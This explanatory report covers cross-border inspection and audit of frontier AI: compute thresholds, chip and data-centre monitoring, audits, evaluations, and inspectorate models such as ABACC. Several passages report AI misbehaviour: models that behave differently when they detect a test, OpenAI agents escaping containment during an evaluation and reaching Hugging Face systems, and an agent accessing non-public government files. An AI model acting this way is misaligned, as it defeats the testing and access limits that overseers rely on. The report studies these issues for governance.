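# International inspection and audit of frontier AI among states with differing values

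## What it means to inspect, audit and report on frontier AI across borders

Verification of frontier AI is how one state determines whether another is keeping an agreed commitment about its most advanced AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the systems that companies and governments build on them. As of early December 2026, no group of states has put such a process into operation, and the material to learn from consists of technical proposals, the record of arms control, and a few new national schemes for examining AI companies at home.

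*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways for one state to check on another. Unilateral verification relies on methods that need no permission, such as satellites and intelligence work. In cooperative verification, one state (the Prover) tries to show that it is complying, and another state or an international body (the Verifier) weighs the evidence. A state may well have to play both roles at once. Unilateral verification is of limited use for AI because no state can reliably learn from outside what computations another is running. Most of the subject therefore concerns what a government would agree to show.

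### How a frontier model comes about, and where an outsider can look

The work starts with AI chips, processors designed for vast amounts of simple arithmetic. Very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced lithography machines. An outsider with access to factory records could count new chips as they leave. Chips already in the world are harder to find. The paper cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more, though probably not enough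 to rule out a hidden site.

Owners install the chips in data centres, which need large power supplies and extensive cooling equipment, and the cooling equipment makes them recognisable from above. Satellite images reliably reveal facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, but may miss smaller ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also describes a cheap way to check a chip's location, which it calls new but not invasive. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

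The next stage is the training run, the computation that produces the model. The chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, a huge set of numbers, until its outputs fit the training data. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. In mid-2025 Harack and colleagues estimated that the largest models required tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. From outside, a run is visible mainly through its electricity use. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary of September 2026, points to early results suggesting that patterns of power use help to distinguish training from other computing. Those patterns do not show which data went in or what the model is for. A developer can also split one run among several data centres, so that no single site shows its full size. According to heise online's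 *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from post-training, the refinement of a model for particular tasks after the main run. A rule that counts only the main run would miss that work.

Training produces a file of weights, which outsiders can observe very little about on their own. Satellite images can't show whether the file has been copied, and nobody can recall the weights once they leave the developer's control. If the developer cooperates, a checker can take a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, and use it later to confirm that the model being tested is the same one.

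Once a model is deployed, anyone can put questions to it if it is a public service, but outsiders need records to see how a model is used inside a company or ministry. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on a Tsinghua University website, argues that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident logs of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Such logging fails for openly released weights, which people can modify and run on consumer hardware for a few thousand dollars.

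Most opportunities to observe therefore come at the beginning, when the process is physical and expensive. That is why so many proposals focus on computing power, or compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that frontier AI requires compute, large amounts of it are detectable, a supplier can withhold it, engineers can measure it, and few companies control it. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

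### One training run, seen five ways

Suppose that a company trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40 per cent of that, the run comes to

50,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose also that the company's government has promised a foreign partner that it will report every training run above 10^26 FLOP and allow no release of a model that large before an agreed test of whether it can help with biological weapons. The 10^26 figure is a compute threshold, the amount of computation at which a duty begins.

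The government first makes a *declaration*, a formal statement of what it holds or does. For example, it might state the site, dates and number of chips for a training run. The declaration may be false, but it is useful because it is specific enough for someone to contradict.

*Monitoring* is continuous or repeated observation, usually from a distance or by installed devices. Here it might mean reading a sealed power meter. At the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, 50,000 chips draw about 50 megawatts. If the meter shows that load for 135 days and the declaration covers only 90 of them, a third of the electricity went to undeclared uses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this compute accounting, which means checking that the declared uses add up to the total the sensors imply.

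An *inspection* is a visit by authorised people to check a declaration or a suspicion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) defines inspectors as employees of a verification authority with specific monitoring or inspection tasks. At this site they would count chips, compare serial numbers with the list, and check that no cable bypasses the meter. They could do all of this properly and still not learn what the model can do.

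An *audit* is a structured examination of a model, a developer's records or its safety procedures against a stated standard. The auditors in this case check whether the company ran the biology test before release, on the version it released, and in the way the standard requires. They might also rerun a sample of the logged computation to see whether it gives the logged result. They may do all of this without visiting the data centre.

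An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might ask it for help with a pathogen and score the answers. The scores cannot show how much compute went into the model or whether the company has a second one. They also need careful interpretation, because some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* attributes this finding to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

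People use "inspect", "audit" and "report" loosely, which could cause serious problems between governments. A minister who offers "audits" may mean a review of company documents, while the other side expects to send its own inspectors to the site.

Even all five methods together, applied honestly to this run, could not show whether there was another run elsewhere. Baker and colleagues build their whole framework around that gap. A Verifier has to establish that the declared uses of compute obey the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, either in the idle hours of known data centres or in hidden ones. The second task is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden capacity will be the first thing to fail.

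### Why a state would want assurance about another state's AI

One reason is that accidents can spread beyond the country where they start. In July 2026 OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a United Nations scientific panel regards the episode as an unusually clear warning of how people could lose control of AI. The article also covers an OpenAI agent that accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Both incidents happened in testing, before the systems reached any customer, so assurances given to a foreign government only at release would have come too late.

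Misuse is another risk that crosses borders. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and the more serious fear is that a model will make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Even a state that regulates its own developers strictly remains exposed to careless developers abroad.

States also fear that others will exploit their restraint, a problem with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states are each deciding whether to hold back a powerful model until it passes a safety test. Each would rather both wait than both rush. But each would most like to rush while the other waits, and least like to wait while the other rushes. Rushing therefore looks better whatever the other side does, so both rush. Verification changes this calculation if it catches the rush early enough for the other side to respond, because the cheat then gains no lead. Proof that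 arrives a year later is usually too late to have this effect.

The dilemma doesn't fit every case. A state that thinks an untested model would hurt its own people first has a reason to wait whatever other states do. A state that believes it is well ahead may see little to gain from mutual inspection. President Trump expressed this view in September, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

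Countries with no frontier developers have a simpler interest, which is to get assurance about the models developed elsewhere. British and American government institutes test leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) asks why the assurance these two countries get should not be available to the other 191 UN member states.

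### What differing values change

States disagree about which AI behaviour is harmful. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, before the United States and China began their dialogue on AI, the American side spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, while the Chinese ambassador spoke of checking the brakes before setting off. Views can also conflict directly. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access and not from technological barriers. On that view, openly releasing a strong model contributes to safety, even though it would violate a rule against proliferation.

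States also distrust each other's inspectors, and would even if they agreed on how to define harm. The Lowy Institute commentary gives the two usual suspicions, that a country with its own frontier laboratories might go easy on them or might use an inspection to spy on a rival's methods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategic information, and that a third party everyone trusts is hard to find.

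These two problems need different remedies. A neutral laboratory would still have to be told what to test for, and an agreed list of forbidden capabilities would not stop an inspector from copying the weights. States have some basis for progress on both problems. The United States and China share worries about attacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons and unsupervised agents, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites a precedent for cooperation on inspection, the joint work by the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War.

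### What exists, and what would have to come first

There is no international inspectorate for frontier AI. According to Accascina, no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and no arrangement exists for evaluating training runs. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Two months later, Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology.

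Within the United States, California's law on frontier AI requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and lets government bodies check the claims, and six American companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Internationally, the United States and China have agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, though it was not yet operational in mid-November, when VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) appeared. Later that month their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

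Experts disagree about whether a full regime is technically possible. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. For checks built into the hardware, the UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Given this range, it makes sense to start with methods that don't require new chips. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could give some assurance with little preparation.

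States building such a regime would first have to choose claims that both sides accept and somebody can check, and then decide who checks them. Next they would settle what each government declares and which incidents it reports, since monitoring chips and auditing models both require a declaration to compare against. Inspectors would need access that does not expose the host's secrets, and everyone would need to know in advance what happens if someone suspects a violation. In many regions the plan would then meet resistance from two older diplomatic habits. Consensus lets one objection defeat a proposal, and non-interference is the norm of staying out of a member's internal affairs. Both are strong in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). A data centre in Malaysia with American chips and a Chinese customer would raise nearly all of these questions.

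## Choosing claims that states with different values can agree to check

An inspector needs a claim, meaning a statement about particular things that evidence could contradict. Almost any government would sign the sentence "frontier AI must be safe", but it specifies no model, harm or date, so nothing found in a data centre could prove it false. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, addresses the step from broad goals to "concrete, checkable claims" before discussing methods of verification.

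### From a goal to a claim

Choosing a claim to check is mostly a matter of narrowing it. Two governments that start from "safe AI" first have to say which harm they mean and which models the duty covers. In the example of the 50,000 chips, they had settled on help with biological weapons and on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. They also need to agree on an event that triggers the duty, a test, a passing score and a form of evidence. The final claim might read, "Before releasing the model on 1 March, the company ran the agreed biology test on those same weights, and the model scored below the agreed limit." Each part of that claim could turn out to be false. For example, the company may have run the test late or on a different version of the model.

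Checking a narrower claim also gives states less assurance that a model is safe. A model that passes the biology test might still help a criminal break into a hospital's network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says an ideal agreement might make development depend on international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Because AI safety is still too poorly understood for that, the paper uses the amount of computing in the main training run as a proxy. Inspectors can measure that amount, but nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

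*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that nations are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. That seems right, but there is a risk that governments will therefore regulate whatever is easiest to count.

Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to checking a claim, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The names suggest how each would apply to the biology test. Under oversight, people with the authority to ask questions would read the company's records and interview its staff. A proof-based check would rely on evidence that is hard to fake, whoever supplies it, such as a cryptographic fingerprint tying the test result to the released weights. An infrastructure-based check would use the equipment itself, for example through a device that records what the chips ran. Oversight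 needs the least new technology but the most trust in people. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

What engineers should build also depends on which claims states choose to check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo suggests two candidates, that the model running on a given set of chips is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo, which develops verification tools, asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools work for only one claim. A government that waits for the technology before choosing its claims may therefore delay the technology.

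### What governments have said they want

The two leading AI powers have said little that an inspector could use. At Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump rejected global regulation but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that China's foreign ministry recorded him calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", with no specific safety mechanism. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper.

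These positions conflict less than they appear to. Trump rejected global rules, which leaves room for a promise between two governments. Xi asked for coordination but, in the published accounts, did not offer access to any Chinese laboratory. In July he had also called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xiao (2026), at a Tsinghua University research centre, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing has yet to set out a clear public agenda for its dialogue with Washington.

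The US and Chinese governments already examine or control models before release, for their own purposes. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American officials using export controls to decide which models reach the public, which is in effect a licensing system. China reviews AI services before launch to control what they generate, and MacCarthy thinks officials could easily adapt that review to safety. In an interview for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service. However, the Chinese framework that lists models deceiving their evaluators or breaking out of test environments as safety concerns is only guidance.

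The most specific request for international verification has come from smaller powers. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call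 to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General backed the idea.

Twenty-two people signed at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may explain why some counts give 21 countries. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent.

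These signatories have different political systems. In the text they signed, they call for human control and respect for international law but never mention democracy. This is some evidence that governments with different values can agree on the wording of a safety demand, but only weak evidence that they would accept inspectors, because signing committed them to very little. The Call is not binding, sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, 2026).

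A state's absence from the list of signatories is also hard to interpret. Britain did not sign, yet its AI Security Institute has a budget of almost $90 million, compared with $15 million for its American counterpart, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. France published its own statement on 9 November, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which begins by affirming a common responsibility to build advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. Canada, which had signed the September text, issued the same statement as a joint declaration.

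Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, supported the Call on the EU's behalf. The EU also has experience with the domestic version of what the Call proposes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists it, with the United States and China, among the governments whose laws or initiatives provide for oversight bodies to audit AI safety, but notes that these schemes also rely on developers' own reports, which cannot replace outside verification. Singapore was the only ASEAN member on the first list of supporters. The others may still join because the text remains open, and a government's absence from the list does not prove that it objects to inspection.

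Some critics think a global agreement is the wrong goal. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that an agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws now and hold developers liable. That would help with domestic developers, but it would not assure either the EU or the United States about a laboratory in a rival state.

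### From a warning to a halt

The commitments now under discussion range from a phone call to a worldwide stop. The claims below are illustrations of what each might promise.

| Commitment | A claim that could prove false | What others would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of incidents | The government gave notice within three days of learning that a model had escaped a test | The notice, and enough of the developer's logs to date the event |
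| Declare large runs | The list includes every run above 10^26 FLOP | Sites, dates and chip numbers, with power or network readings to compare |
| Test before release | The released model completed the agreed test first | Test records, a fingerprint of the weights and perhaps the model itself |
| Cap training | No run exceeded the limit | The use of every large group of chips, and a search for hidden ones |
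| Halt development | Nobody is training or researching more capable systems | All of this, plus small groups of chips and the work of researchers |

Even the first row requires more than most governments can deliver today. Lee and Hedlin argue that American and Chinese AI companies do not yet supply the information Washington and Beijing would need to warn each other. No federal law in the United States specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, so it may never learn of an incident that it should warn China about.

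The rows are ordered by how much a state gives up, which does not quite match how much it reveals. A test before release may expose a company's most valuable asset, its model, to a handful of outsiders. A cap could keep the model's contents private but require observation of data centres across the whole country.

The claims also shift from positive to negative on the way down. One good record can support a positive claim such as "We ran the test", but a negative claim such as "We have no other run" again requires ruling out hidden computing, which is difficult. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A declaration presented as complete already includes a negative claim, and a cap or a halt consists almost entirely of negative claims.

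Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, set out a full proposal at the demanding end of the range in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that nobody knows how to make an AI far smarter than humans safe, and that states should prevent its creation until somebody does. They propose to ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The United States and China would form the first executive council.

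That limit is low. The draft estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both training runs would have been illegal. The 50,000-chip run described earlier would pass the limit in about 14 hours. The limit is cautious because, according to the draft, setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Models trained at the limit will also become more capable as algorithms and data improve.

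A low limit is harder to police. Take chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and a developer willing to wait 90 days:

chips needed = FLOP limit ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds)

Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 chips, which draw roughly 32 megawatts, well above the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably reveal a site. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 chips and a third of a megawatt, which would fit in a modest server room. Satellites would be of little use in finding it. The draft therefore has intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips and bring them into monitored facilities, while others track each new chip from the factory. It also uses whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one party demands because it suspects another.

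The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Evidence of such research would come from interviews and whistleblowers, since ideas can't be detected through electricity use. This is probably the part that a distrustful state would find hardest to believe and the part most open to abuse, because a government could use it to question any scientist it chose.

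Scher and colleagues admit many of the agreement's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the agreement would open some paths to authoritarian control. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They argue for including everyone because a narrower pause would gain too little time. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President Vance raising the same worry. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said that he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well.

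Public positions in late 2026 are much nearer the top of the table. The American and Chinese incident channel belongs in the first row, and the Call for Control reaches the third. Better technology alone may not move states further down. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis is mainly technical, but they concede that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop a regime before technical limits do.

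### Claims that need shared politics, and claims that do not

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot, and two honest inspectors from politically opposed states have to report on it. They see the same records and ask the model the same questions. They would probably disagree about every claim in the left column below and agree about every claim in the right column.

| Needs shared political values | Does not need them |
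|---|---|
| The model does not threaten social stability | The training run used less than 10^26 FLOP |
| The model's answers reflect democratic values | The model completed the agreed test for help with weapons |
| The model treats contested history responsibly | The weights that the company tested are the ones it released |

The inspectors would argue about the first column because each would have to decide what stability or democracy means before looking at the evidence. Their governments defined the terms in the second column when they wrote the agreement. One inspector may think the weapons test matters because terrorists threaten the state, and the other because terrorists threaten individual liberty, but both can read the date on the log.

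Narrowing some claims can let states with different values agree to check them. A foreign inspector would not have to approve of any Chinese content rule to confirm that a Chinese company filed its content assessment before launch. But that confirmation would be of little use to the inspector's government, because the filing procedure protects China's idea of order. A claim has to be both checkable and useful to the party that receives the assurance.

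A shared worry does not always produce a claim that both states can agree to check. Xiao thinks that systemic risks, such as harm to children and disruption of employment, may be the least politically sensitive subject for the United States and China, which makes them a good place for diplomats to begin. But inspectors checking the claim "AI does not harm children" would have to judge a question of values, since the two states differ over what children should see. Xiao considers misuse by criminals and terrorists the most promising area for early cooperation, and claims about it are easier to write. She suggests, among other things, a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable cyber activities using AI.

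Even if states agree about values, they still have secrets to protect. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, compares four areas of research by the risks of cooperating on them. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or let one side plant a backdoor in a shared system. The paper finds that shared protocols and research into verification mechanisms may be well suited to cooperation. It does not claim that these are the best areas, and it leaves the specific benefits of each area for later work.

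Rivals can easily agree that a chatbot should not help anyone make a pathogen, but a good test of this contains questions about making pathogens, and the answers show what its designers know. Bucknall and colleagues warn that evaluations for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities can leak security information to the other party. Two states might therefore do better to jointly develop a way to prove that a test took place than to write the test together. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similarly narrow exchange in the early 1960s, when American officials shared the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the Americans could explain the early locks without revealing how the weapons worked.

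### Whether technical claims are neutral

Limiting claims to numbers may not keep politics out of them, because someone still has to choose the standards. When the American company Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model on safety grounds, somebody had to classify the model as potentially catastrophic. Dong, a Chinese critic of American AI governance, objects that the standards for doing so came predominantly from American institutions and suited American products, with little openness about who carried out the assessment. The choice of standards matters because a list of dangerous capabilities includes only the dangers that its drafters thought of and knew how to test.

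Thresholds favour some states too, though not always the same ones. A duty to declare runs above 10^26 FLOP falls on the few countries whose companies can afford them. A cap such as MIRI's lets people keep using existing AI but forbids new training runs at the same scale, so a country without a strong model of its own could not build one. The United States might see that cap as giving up its lead, while Indonesia or Kenya might see it as losing the chance to catch up. FLOP also measures the computation used in training rather than the capability of the model, so two developers with the same allowance will produce different models if one has better algorithms.

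*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that compute rules for general-purpose models are contentious, partly because they affect the distribution of power, so it proposes applying compute rules only to military AI. Fewer companies would object to that, but the same chips can do military and civilian work on the same day. Inspectors would have to determine what a computation is for, which is harder than measuring its size.

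The better reply to Dong separates the choice of a claim from the check. A speed limit reflects a judgment about how many deaths a society will accept for faster journeys. It suits some drivers better than others, but a radar reading of 94 kilometres an hour is the same for all of them. Similarly, governments can bargain openly over where to put a compute threshold and then agree on whether a particular run crossed it. They can do this without calling the threshold neutral, as long as they prefer it to having none.

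That reply works only if the states bound by the number helped choose it or received something in return. The Call for Control hints at such a bargain by asking that countries in all regions get access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. MIRI's draft allows changes to the thresholds, but it is weaker here because the council that governs the agreement begins with only two countries.

Some checks will also require judgment. Once the parties agree how to count FLOP, there is little left to argue about. But in a weapons test, somebody has to decide how much help is too much, and graders from different countries may score the same answer differently. The parties can fix the questions and scoring in advance, though a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass the test. Any threshold will also soon be outdated, because algorithms keep improving. States that accepted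 it as a scientific fact will be badly prepared for the argument over changing it, so the agreement should specify from the start who can reopen the threshold for negotiation and how often.

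## Choosing who inspects

After two governments have agreed on a claim, somebody has to check it. The power meter at the 50,000-chip data centre gives everyone the same reading, but a foreign government will still ask who read it, who employs that person, and whether the host picked them.

States have five main options. They can inspect each other, create a new body by treaty, or give the job to an existing international body. Neighbouring states can set up a regional inspectorate. Or each state can have a national institute examine that state's developers, and the others can agree to accept its findings.

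| Who inspects | Who pays | Who can keep an inspector out | Who would believe the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials of the other state | Each state, for its own team | The host, by refusing a name or a visa | The state that sent them, and its friends |
| A new treaty body | All members, on an agreed scale | The host, within limits that the treaty sets | Most members, unless a rival controls the staff or the money |
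| An existing body | Its present members, who would have to pay more | The host, under the body's current rules | States that already trust it, on subjects it knows |
| A regional inspectorate | The states of the region | The neighbours, who draw up the list together | The neighbours, and outsiders if somebody else checks the work |
| National institutes | Each state's taxpayers | The home government, which hires the staff | Allies, and hardly any hostile state |

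Nearly every arrangement gives the host some say over who inspects it. Under the standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state may object to a named inspector, and the agency then proposes another. Repeated refusals go to the agency's board. Governments can also keep inspectors out by halting inspections or revoking visas. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how inspections collapsed under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023. When two states inspect each other without a third party, an unrelated dispute can end the inspections.

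### What past treaties chose

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines who carried out inspections under earlier agreements. The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. It distinguishes inspectors sent by the parties, inspectors from an organisation the treaty created, and inspectors borrowed from an existing organisation.

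Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent for bilateral ones. The paper gives percentages without counts, but the figures would fit 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, 99 mechanisms in total. If so, more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors, which is rather weak support for the paper's conclusion that a multilateral AI treaty "requires a purpose-built inspectorate".

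The pattern has a good practical reason, though. If each of *n* states inspects all the others, the treaty needs *n*(*n* − 1) inspecting relationships. Two states need 2, 20 states need 380, and the 193 members of the United Nations would need 37,056. The paper adds that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

The correlation cannot show that institutions inspect better. The database records what negotiators chose, so a high percentage may reflect habit as much as success. Several mechanisms also often come from one treaty. The bilateral treaties given as examples were all between Washington and Moscow, so the 95 per cent may partly describe how two superpowers preferred to deal with each other. Under one of them, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen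 years and checked the trucks that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

None of those inspectors had to judge software. Andersson Sundén and colleagues concede that the comparison is weak here, since sarin has no civilian use while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The chemical weapons inspection rules written in 1997 also still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Still, many states have let an international organisation's staff into sensitive sites, so there is precedent for an AI treaty that asks for such access.

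### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil combined mutual inspection with a common agency, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the database's categories. They had competed in nuclear technology, and neither had put its whole programme under international safeguards. In the mid-1980s, according to the news agency IPS, presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney agreed that their countries should be open to each other. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, records that a Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987 and an Argentine one visited Brazil's at Aramar in 1988. Reciprocal inspections began with a joint declaration in November 1990, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The following July the two governments founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of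 Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

As a rule, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, ABACC, sends Argentines to inspect Brazilian facilities and Brazilians to inspect Argentine ones. The two countries lend it about 100 inspectors, and it has about ten technical staff of its own in Rio de Janeiro. A commission with two members from each country prepares the list of qualified inspectors, so neither government can fill the list alone.

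*30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) describes how a visit works. Headquarters briefs the inspectors on the plant and any open questions, and gives them the accounts from the last visit, seals, sampling flasks and measuring equipment. On site, they compare the operator's records with what the state reported, count and weigh nuclear material, take samples, and check seals and cameras. They write their own conclusions before their assignment ends, because they are not permanent staff and may not be there for the follow-up. Headquarters then evaluates the report a second time and tells the national authority the result. Any discrepancy that nobody can resolve may go to the commission as an anomaly.

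By 2021 ABACC had carried out more than 3,200 inspections, including 114 in the first year of the pandemic. The two countries share the burden fairly evenly. IPS counted 58 Brazilian visits to Argentine sites in 2009 and 60 Argentine visits to Brazilian ones. The system also seems cheap, since NTI puts the cost of a little over 1,200 inspections at about $20 million, or roughly $17,000 each.

Each country has reason to believe these findings because its own people collected the evidence from the other's plants. The rest of the world has less reason, since two neighbours could agree to overlook each other's secrets. So in December 1991 the two countries signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, under which the IAEA verifies ABACC's findings and must make independent measurements. The IAEA saves some effort by taking account of how well the regional system works and trying not to duplicate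 it, but each agency has to reach its own conclusion. The two agencies also plan equipment purchases together and share equipment under common procedures, of which Marzo and colleagues count about forty sets.

Other governments have accepted the arrangement. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states control nuclear exports, recognised the four-way agreement as an alternative to the IAEA's more demanding inspection protocol. ABACC is still training inspectors, and on 3 November it hosted the 24th meeting of the committee that oversees its work with the IAEA (ABACC, 2026).

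ABACC is probably the most useful precedent for the United States and China, but its task was easier than inspecting AI would be. The presidents of Argentina and Brazil had spent years on joint declarations and visits before inspections began. The inspectors count and weigh uranium, and the two countries had only 75 facilities between them in 2021. Inspectors borrowed from the other country would also be a greater worry in AI. The Chinese engineers best able to examine an American laboratory are likely to have worked for its competitors, and they could remember a useful training method without copying any files.

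### A new agency for AI

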